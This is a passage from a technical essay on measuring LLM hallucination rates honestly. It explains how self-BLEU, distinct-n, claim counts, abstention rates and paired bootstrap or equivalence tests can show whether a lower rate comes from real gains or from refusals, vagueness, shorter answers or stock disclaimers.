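| "Ada was born in Lyon in 1931" / "Ben was born during 1942 in Oslo" | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0.27 |
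| "Ada was born in Lyon" / "Ben was born in Oslo" | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.55 |

Within each of the first two pairs, the shared words are "was", "born" and both uses of "in", and the shared sequences are "was born" and "born in". The two pairs therefore get the same score, although the second replaces two cities and two years with continents and a remark about war. If a method for reducing hallucination made this change throughout a set of responses, self-BLEU would stay the same, but the unsupported fraction would probably fall.

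If 1942 was right, the third pair gives the wrong birth year for Ben, but the score is still 0.44. The calculation doesn't use evidence or the prompt, so it can't detect falsehood or irrelevance.

The fourth pair contains the same facts as the first, but one sentence is reworded. This lowers the score from 0.44 to 0.27, which looks like a gain in variety even though no information was added. The fifth pair leaves out both years, and its score rises because the years were among the words that the sentences didn't share. Leaving out a phrase common to both would tend to lower it. Self-BLEU can therefore rise, fall or stay the same when information is removed.

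### Detecting a shared template

Self-BLEU works better for its intended purpose, measuring how varied a model's outputs are. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) tests a model that paraphrases questions, with and without a technique that commits it to definite words earlier in the process. The technique raised ordinary BLEU against human references from 30.8 to 34.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. But it also raised self-BLEU among five outputs for the same question from 59.5 to 81.8, a loss of variety that the ordinary BLEU score alone would not have shown.

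A method that lowers hallucination by making the model fall back on one stock refusal or disclaimer should also raise self-BLEU. Suppose a set of 20 responses has a self-BLEU of 0.10 and two of them become identical refusals. Each refusal then scores 1 because it matches the other exactly, and the average rises to 0.19. If ten responses become that refusal, the average rises to 0.55.

These figures assume that the evaluator scores each response against all the others together, as Zhu and colleagues do. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which accompanies a software package, instead describes self-BLEU as the similarity between all pairs of texts. If the average over pairs also starts at 0.10, two identical refusals raise it only to 0.105, because they are one pair among 190. Ten identical refusals raise it to 0.31. The pairwise average would therefore probably miss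 a small collapse, though it still detects a widespread one.

Removing duplicate texts before scoring can hide even a widespread collapse. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, so a refusal repeated word for word would count once. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also cites research in which self-BLEU did poorly at detecting mode collapse, so a low score doesn't prove that the texts are varied.

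### Settings that change the score

Self-BLEU scores depend on the longest word sequence counted. The first Ada and Ben pair scores 0.44 with sequences of up to two words and 0.34 with up to three. With up to four it scores zero, because the sentences share no four-word sequence and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Changing the maximum length can also reverse a ranking. When Zhu and colleagues tested two text generators on image captions, SeqGAN scored 0.950 and TextGAN 0.942 with sequences of up to two words, so TextGAN looked slightly more varied. With sequences of up to five words, SeqGAN scored 0.489 and TextGAN 0.746, so SeqGAN looked more varied.

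Self-BLEU computed on short word sequences partly measures how common some English words are. *RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic scores for answers to Reddit questions, randomly paired answers with unrelated questions. These mismatched answers still scored 16.6 out of 100 on ordinary BLEU when only single words counted, but 1.5 when sequences of up to four words counted.

Evaluators often avoid the zero by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the counts. Two rules are common. If evaluators replace a count of zero with 0.1, the Ada and Ben pair scores 0.18 with sequences of up to four words. If they instead add 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the one for single words, the pair scores 0.36.

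Self-BLEU depends on the tokenizer. The example treats each word and each year as one unit, but some tokenizers split numbers into single digits. The years 1931 and 1942 then share a "1" and a "9", which raises the precise pair's score from 0.44 to 0.52. The vague pair has no digits, so its score stays at 0.44. With this tokenizer, replacing years with vague phrases would look like an increase in variety.

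When all the other responses serve as references, self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of responses, because each new one gives the others more text to match. Adding "Cem was born in Lyon in 1942" to the first Ada and Ben pair raises self-BLEU from 0.44 to 0.71. Averaging over pairs instead gives 0.57 for the same three sentences. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a common workaround for sets of unequal size, which is to score random subsets with the same number of texts.

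Published scores often leave some of these choices unstated. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) scores each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999, because it was unclear how many sentences Zhu and colleagues had used. Buzzard found very large differences between the versions of self-BLEU in different papers, and noted that the original code may include a sentence among its own references. A sentence always matches itself perfectly, so that mistake would push scores to 1. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports scores of exactly 1 for every model because of a fault in the official code. The name is also ambiguous. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out that an older measure called self-BLEU compares a system's output with its input.

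### Length

Length affects self-BLEU in two opposing ways. A longer response contains more sequences for the other responses to match, which raises their scores. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a response shorter than its references.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* measured the overall effect of length in news summaries by six language models. Scores based on the ratio of distinct words to total words correlated strongly with length, but self-BLEU correlated with it only weakly. *RECOM* found that ordinary scores of overlap and similarity also correlated weakly with length, which typically explained about 7% of their variation. But its answers were all short, so it couldn't show much about responses of several hundred words.

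A weak correlation across a few models doesn't make it safe to ignore length. In the summaries, Mistral had a self-BLEU of 0.036 and StableBeluga 0.047, while no other model exceeded 0.002. When the researchers cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article, both scores fell to zero, and Llama-2 and StableLM now had the highest scores, at 0.001. The overlap in Mistral's and StableBeluga's summaries had evidently depended on the text that was removed. The researchers conclude that scores aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ.

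### One prompt or many

Self-BLEU can measure overlap among many answers to one prompt or among single answers to many prompts, and these are different quantities. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had three model configurations continue each of 100 conversations 50 times. They scored each continuation against the other 49 for the same conversation and got averages of 0.71 to 0.84. The news summaries, each of a different article, scored below 0.05. Most of the gap presumably comes from this difference in prompts, though the texts and settings also differed. De Timmerman and colleagues note that some overlap was inevitable because all 50 continuations of a conversation followed the same one-line description of what to say.

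High self-BLEU among answers to the same factual question can be a good sign. A model that has learned when Ilse Varga was born should give the same year each time, whereas the chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai was guessing. A method that stops a model from guessing may therefore raise this score. Across different questions, self-BLEU mainly reflects shared phrasing, and a rise more likely means that the model has adopted a template.

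Chakrabarti doesn't state which kind of response set the experiment used, or the sequence length, tokenizer or smoothing. The scores, roughly 0.09 to 0.15, look more like scores for responses to different prompts, but that is a guess based on other studies, which used different settings.

The comparison between steered and control responses can still be valid despite this gap. For each model, the two conditions have the same number of responses and almost the same response lengths, and the same code presumably scored both sets. Comparing self-BLEU between models would be less reliable, because the sets range from 20 to 86 responses. A bigger problem is that steered and control responses share openings, which brings their two scores closer together and would make a change in the later wording look smaller than it was.

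It is also hard to judge whether a change in self-BLEU is small. A real difference in variety can accompany a change much smaller than the largest in Chakrabarti's table, which itself looks tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* examined a set of essays of nearly equal length, in which those written by people alone had a self-BLEU of 0.018 and those written with InstructGPT had 0.022. Although the difference was only 0.004, the essays written alone were also more varied by the paper's other measures.

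Chakrabarti labels self-BLEU "stylistic diversity" and uses the claim count, not self-BLEU, as the table's measure of information. The steady self-BLEU scores are decent evidence that steering didn't make the model repeat a stock disclaimer throughout its responses. They don't support the description of the output as "equally informative", which therefore depends on the claim count alone.

### Other measures of variety

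Distinct-n is simpler than self-BLEU. It divides the number of different n-grams in a set by the total number. The precise Ada and Ben pair and the vague pair each have 9 different words out of 14, so both have a distinct-1 of 0.64.

Unlike self-BLEU, distinct-n depends heavily on length, because a longer text repeats more of its words. If a writer drew words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a text of 100 words would contain about 95 different ones and a text of 1,000 words about 632. Distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 with no change in how the writer chose words. The length-adjusted form divides the number of different words by the number expected from such random draws:

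adjusted distinct-1 = different words / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C])

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C the number of words in the text. Both texts would then score about 1. The correction is only approximate for real language, in which some words are far more common than others. Another solution is to calculate the ratio within windows of fixed length and average the results.

Two measures that both allow for length can still disagree. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained the small model GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds, the average share of different words within 100-word windows had risen from 0.746 to 0.841, but the total number of different words in texts of equal length had fallen by 43%. The direction of change in self-BLEU depended on how Srivastava split the text. With splits at line breaks, it rose in some runs and fell in others, whereas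 with fixed windows of 50 tokens it fell in every run.

Embedding similarity compares meaning instead of wording. A model converts each text to a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The evaluator then averages the similarity over pairs of texts. The reworded sentence about Ben would have nearly the same embedding as the original, so a paraphrase shouldn't look like new content. *Self-Foveate* (2025), which generates instructions for training models, measures variety of wording with self-BLEU and variety of meaning with embedding distance.

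Embedding scores can be too coarse in practice. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Average similarity ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across nine sets of human and machine-written news texts, and the score didn't separate the human texts from the machine-written ones.

Semantic entropy sorts responses into groups that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) uses it because making a model's word choices more random often yields paraphrases of one answer. Four answers that give Ada's birth year as 1931 in different words form one group and have an entropy of zero, while four answers with four different years have an entropy of 2 bits. But four answers that place her birth "in peacetime" also form one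 group, so semantic entropy can't distinguish a model that consistently gives the right year from one that consistently avoids giving any.

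## How to report these figures beside a hallucination rate

Readers need several figures side by side because no single figure covers every explanation for a lower hallucination rate. Results published in 2026 tend to include only some of these figures.

### What leaderboards and developers publish

Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval and hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise more than 7,700 articles. The prompt limits each summary to a fifth of the article's length. A detection model scores every summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara also lists the average length of the summaries and the answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, and Vectara warns that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles.

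With the two extra columns, readers can work out how much of a gap refusals or length could explain. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. If a model refused 5% of the articles and had a rate of 3.3% on the rest, its rate would have been at most 8.1% had it answered everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the new leaderboard with 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. If every word carried the same risk of an error, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to be about 4.4 times as long as Flash-Lite's for length alone to explain that gap.

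For the GPT-5 generation, OpenAI changed what it counts and charted the share of wrong claims on FActScore biographies and two parts of LongFact. On the biographies with browsing off, OpenAI reported rates from 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking to 37.7% for the worst of seven models. With browsing on, it reported 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. These charts give one rate for each model and test but no claim counts. Readers can tell that gpt-5-main gave less information than GPT-4o only because OpenAI's separate chart of ChatGPT traffic included correct claims per response.

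OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports the share of responses that contain any error. The prompts come from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual mistake, and a second figure shows how often the new model repeats that mistake. The text of that section gives no response length, claim count or abstention rate, even though per-response rates fall most easily when answers get shorter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists only the same hallucination test.

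Prompts chosen this way may also favour new models. Every conversation is in the set because some earlier model got it wrong, so a new model with the same overall accuracy would probably look better than the models whose errors users flagged. OpenAI cautions that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning doesn't cover the comparison between models. It would help to know which models produced the flagged answers.

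The Astra card handles length much better in its section on health. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against a rubric, and long answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts each score to a standard length of 2,000 characters, and prints the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length together. On the main HealthBench set, the older GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than Astra (58.4 against 56.9), but its answers are also longer, averaging 2,313 characters against 1,760. After the adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. Readers who distrust the adjustment can undo it using the other two numbers. The same three numbers would be useful beside the hallucination rate, where longer answers probably make a model look worse.

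A rate is also hard to judge without the number of test items. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later changed it back. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's relative reduction was therefore 66% or 79%, depending on the version of the post. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points. That much noise hardly matters for a score of 80%, but it is as large as Astra's hallucination rate. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card omits the number of test items for this benchmark. With 500 items, the 95% interval around 4.2% would run from about 2.4% to 6.0%, and with 5,000, from about 3.6% to 4.8%.

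Abstention gets more attention in tests with short answers. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for accuracy and for how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and 15th on the second score. It also ranked first on the index that combines them, so the index alone would not have shown its weakness on the second score.

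*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a full report for long answers. Its LongWiki test has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph, with answers checked against Wikipedia. The paper reports the refusal rate, precision, Recall@32 and F1@32, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had practically the same F1@32, 58.5%, but Haiku had higher precision (65.2% against 57.0%) and Sonnet had higher recall (65.0% against 59.0%). The main results don't include the average length or number of claims, so readers can't tell how much more Sonnet wrote.

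### A reporting table

The figures in this table are enough to test most explanations for a lower hallucination rate. An evaluator should report every figure for both sides of the comparison.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts, and the share each model answered | The rate may have fallen because a model declined hard prompts, and a small test gives an imprecise rate |
| Tokens or words per response, and the share of responses cut off by the cap | Shorter responses tend to have lower rates, and a cap can hide a difference in natural length |
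| Supported, unsupported and undecided claims per response | The rate alone can't separate corrected errors from deleted ones, padding or claims too vague to check |
| The rate from pooled claims and the average rate per response | Pooling gives long responses more weight, so the two can move differently |
| Coverage of a list of expected facts | A response can lose important facts while its claim count stays the same |
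| Specificity, or helpfulness as judged by readers | True claims can be vague, obvious or irrelevant |
| Self-BLEU, with its settings | A model may have fallen back on a stock phrase |

The share answered is easier to interpret if the test includes questions that a model ought to decline. On short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of 13 models, at 26.8% of the questions it answered, but it wrongly refused 56.8% of the questions. GPT-4o wrongly refused only 4.1% and had a hallucination rate of 45.2%. When they asked about animals, medicines and products that don't exist, GPT-4o treated them as real 42.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for Llama. So GPT-4o's tendency to answer, which was a strength on the first set of questions, was a weakness on the second.

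If a cap cuts off nearly every response, the evaluator should repeat at least part of the test without the cap to see whether one model would have stopped earlier than another.

If the report prints only one row of the table, it should be the three claim counts. Readers can then calculate the rate with undecided claims either left out or counted as unsupported. The counts should cover the same stretch of text as the rate, which Chakrabarti's did not. The report should also name the extractor and the verifier and say how often people agree with the verifier's labels, which was 76.8% of the time for LongWiki.

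The specificity row takes the most work to fill in because no standard measure exists. Evaluators can compare paired responses blind or, with less effort, count dates, numbers and names. A helpfulness rating covers relevance as well as specificity.

For self-BLEU, Buzzard sets a good example by naming the program, sacrebleu, and publishing the formula and the number of outputs in each set. A complete description would add the maximum length of the word sequences compared, the tokenizer and any smoothing.

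### Intervals paired and resampled by prompt

Some prompts are much harder than others, and this variation can swamp the difference between two models. The remedy is to give both models the same prompts, subtract one rate from the other for each prompt, and average the differences. If σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two models' rates across prompts and ρ is the correlation between them, then

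variance of the differences = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. Each model's hallucination rate has a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.68 because both do badly on obscure people. The differences between their rates then have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the 95% interval around the average difference is about 4 points either way. If each model answered a separate set of 100 prompts, the interval would be about 7 points either way, too wide to detect many real improvements.

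An evaluator can also get the interval by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, take both models' responses with all their claims.
3. Calculate the difference between the two rates in this new set.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

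This also works for pooled rates, where the simple formula doesn't apply. With only about 20 prompts, the intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow.

It would be a mistake to resample individual claims. Claims in the same response share a subject, so if the model knows little about Ilse Varga, many of the claims about her will be wrong. A test with 100 responses of 20 claims each has 2,000 claims, but they carry less information than 2,000 independent ones. If m is the number of claims per response and c is the correlation between claims in the same response, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of about

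1 + (m − 1)c

With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 690 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the interval about 40% too narrow. Similarly, generating several responses to each prompt reduces random variation within a prompt but doesn't add new prompts, so the evaluator should average each prompt's responses before resampling.

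### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

A difference isn't statistically significant at the usual level if its 95% interval contains zero. That can happen because the difference is tiny or because the test was too small to measure it, so a researcher who wants to find "no significant difference" in length or claim count can get that result by using fewer prompts. The rough interval for the change in Qwen3-8B's claim count under steering ran from −30% to +11%, which is consistent with no change but also with a loss of a quarter of the claims.

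Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the true difference lies inside it. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One test has to reject a decrease as large as the margin and the other an increase as large as the margin. In practice this means checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −margin and +margin. (It is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.)

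The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that just contains the interval. The margin should also depend on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. With a margin of 10% for the claim count and a control rate of 30%, a method could lower the rate to 22.2% just by deleting a tenth of the claims, all of them unsupported. To rule out deletion as the cause of any drop larger than 5 points, the researcher needs a margin of about 6.7%.

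Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many prompts. If the paired differences in Qwen3-8B's claim count had a standard deviation of 3 claims, an experiment would need about 110 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10%, even if steering had no effect on the count. Chakrabarti had 23 pairs, so even a measured change of exactly zero would have a 90% interval of about 13% either way.

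### A comparison on 100 prompts

Suppose a developer asks an old model, A, and a new model, B, for biographies of the same 100 people. Both have a cap of 600 tokens. A answers every prompt and B declines eight. The developer has chosen the margins for length, claim count, coverage and specificity in advance. All the numbers are invented.

The first table adds up the claims. The middle column leaves out the eight people about whom B declined to write.

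| | A, all 100 prompts | A, the 92 prompts B answered | B, the same 92 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1,352 | 1,288 | 1,334 |
| Unsupported claims | 540 | 460 | 276 |
| Undecided claims | 108 | 92 | 184 |
| All claims | 2,000 | 1,840 | 1,794 |
| Pooled rate, undecided claims left out | 28.5% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Pooled rate, undecided claims counted as unsupported | 32.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

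On the 92 prompts that both models answered, A's hallucination rate is 26.3% and B's is 17.1%, a relative reduction of 35%. Using A's rate on all the prompts, 28.5%, would raise the reduction to 40%, because B declined the eight prompts on which A did worst. A made 80 unsupported claims and 64 supported ones on those eight. B's refusals may still be good for readers, since they avoided the unsupported claims but also withheld the supported ones, and the report should state this separately.

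B made 2.0 fewer unsupported claims per response than A, but 1.0 more undecided claims and 0.5 more supported ones. Half of the drop in unsupported claims could come from B wording its doubtful claims too vaguely for the verifier to settle. If undecided claims count as unsupported, the rate falls only from 30.0% for A to 25.6% for B, a relative reduction of 15%.

In the worst case for B, all of A's undecided claims are true and all of B's are false. The rates would then be 25.0% for A and 25.6% for B, so there would be no improvement. That is very unlikely, and the developer can test it by having people research a random sample of each model's undecided claims. If 40% of each sample turned out to be false, the estimated rates would be 27.0% for A and 19.5% for B, and most of the improvement would remain.

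Next, the developer calculates a rate for each response and subtracts A's rate from B's for each prompt. With undecided claims left out, the average rates are 27.0% for A and 18.0% for B. The differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the 95% interval around the 9-point drop runs from 4.9 to 13.1 points. With undecided claims counted as unsupported, the averages are 31.0% and 27.0%, and the standard deviation is 22 points. The interval then runs from a drop of 8.6 points to a rise of 0.6, so chance could plausibly explain this 4-point drop but not the 9-point one.

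The second table is for testing whether B's responses resemble A's in other ways. Each 90% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.66 times the standard deviation divided by √92.

| Average per response | A | B | Difference | Standard deviation of differences | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 420 | 410 | −10 | 40 | −17 to −3 | ±21 |
| Claims | 20.0 | 19.5 | −0.5 | 4 | −1.2 to +0.2 | ±1.3 |
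| Expected facts covered | 52% | 51% | −1 point | 12 points | −3.1 to +1.1 points | ±5 points |
| Supported claims with a date, number or name | 8.0 | 7.6 | −0.4 | 3 | −0.9 to +0.1 | ±0.8 |

B's responses are almost certainly a little shorter, since the interval for the difference in tokens excludes zero, but the difference is well within the margin. The cap had little effect because it cut off only nine of A's responses and eight of B's. The differences in claim count and coverage are also within their margins. Coverage looks worse over all 100 prompts because a refusal covers none of the expected facts. If A covered 30% of the expected facts about the eight people B declined to describe, coverage falls from 50% to 47%.

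The last row is inconclusive. The interval for specific claims includes zero, so the data don't show that B became less specific. It also extends beyond the margin, so they don't show that B stayed as specific as A. Many papers would report only "no significant difference" here. But this result and the doubled number of undecided claims are reasons to read some of the pairs and check for vagueness.

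The claim count limits how much of the drop could be due to selective omission. At the end of the interval with the largest reduction, B makes 1.2 (6%) fewer claims per response than A. If A had omitted that many claims, all of them unsupported, its rate would have fallen from 26.3% to 21.3%, a little over half of the drop to B's 17.1%. Self-BLEU, calculated with the same settings on 92 responses from each model, is 0.11 for A and 0.12 for B, so there is no sign of a stock phrase.

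The developer could then justify a statement like this one:

> On the 92 biographies that both models wrote, B's average fraction of unsupported claims was 9 percentage points lower than A's (95% interval: 5 to 13 lower) when undecided claims were left out. It was 4 points lower (95% interval: 9 lower to 1 higher) when undecided claims were counted as unsupported. B declined 8 of the 100 prompts. Length, claim count and coverage on the shared prompts stayed within margins set beforehand, but B's claims may be less specific.

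This is a weaker statement than "hallucinates 40% less". A developer who wanted to make the stronger one would next research the undecided claims and compare the specificity of the pairs on a larger set of prompts.

### Matching each explanation to a figure

Each row of this table lists a way the hallucination rate can fall without any gain in the model's knowledge, and the figure most likely to reveal it.

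| Explanation for the lower rate | Figure that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The model stops earlier | Fewer tokens per response in a run without a cap |
| The model puts its riskier claims later, beyond the cap | A higher rate when responses run to their natural end |
| The model declines hard prompts | A lower share answered, and a smaller drop on the prompts both models answered |
| The model leaves out doubtful claims | Fewer claims per response with no more supported ones, and lower coverage if some of the omitted claims were true |
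| The model makes doubtful claims too vague to check | More undecided claims, and a smaller drop when they count as unsupported |
| The model replaces precise claims with vague or obvious ones | Lower specificity at a similar claim count |
| The model adds true but irrelevant claims | As many unsupported claims per response as before, more supported ones, and lower judged helpfulness |
| The model falls back on a stock phrase | Higher self-BLEU with the same settings and number of responses |
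| Only the long, error-prone responses got shorter | A drop in the pooled rate but not in the average rate per response |
| The test was too small, or a few prompts decided the result | A wide interval when resampling by prompt |
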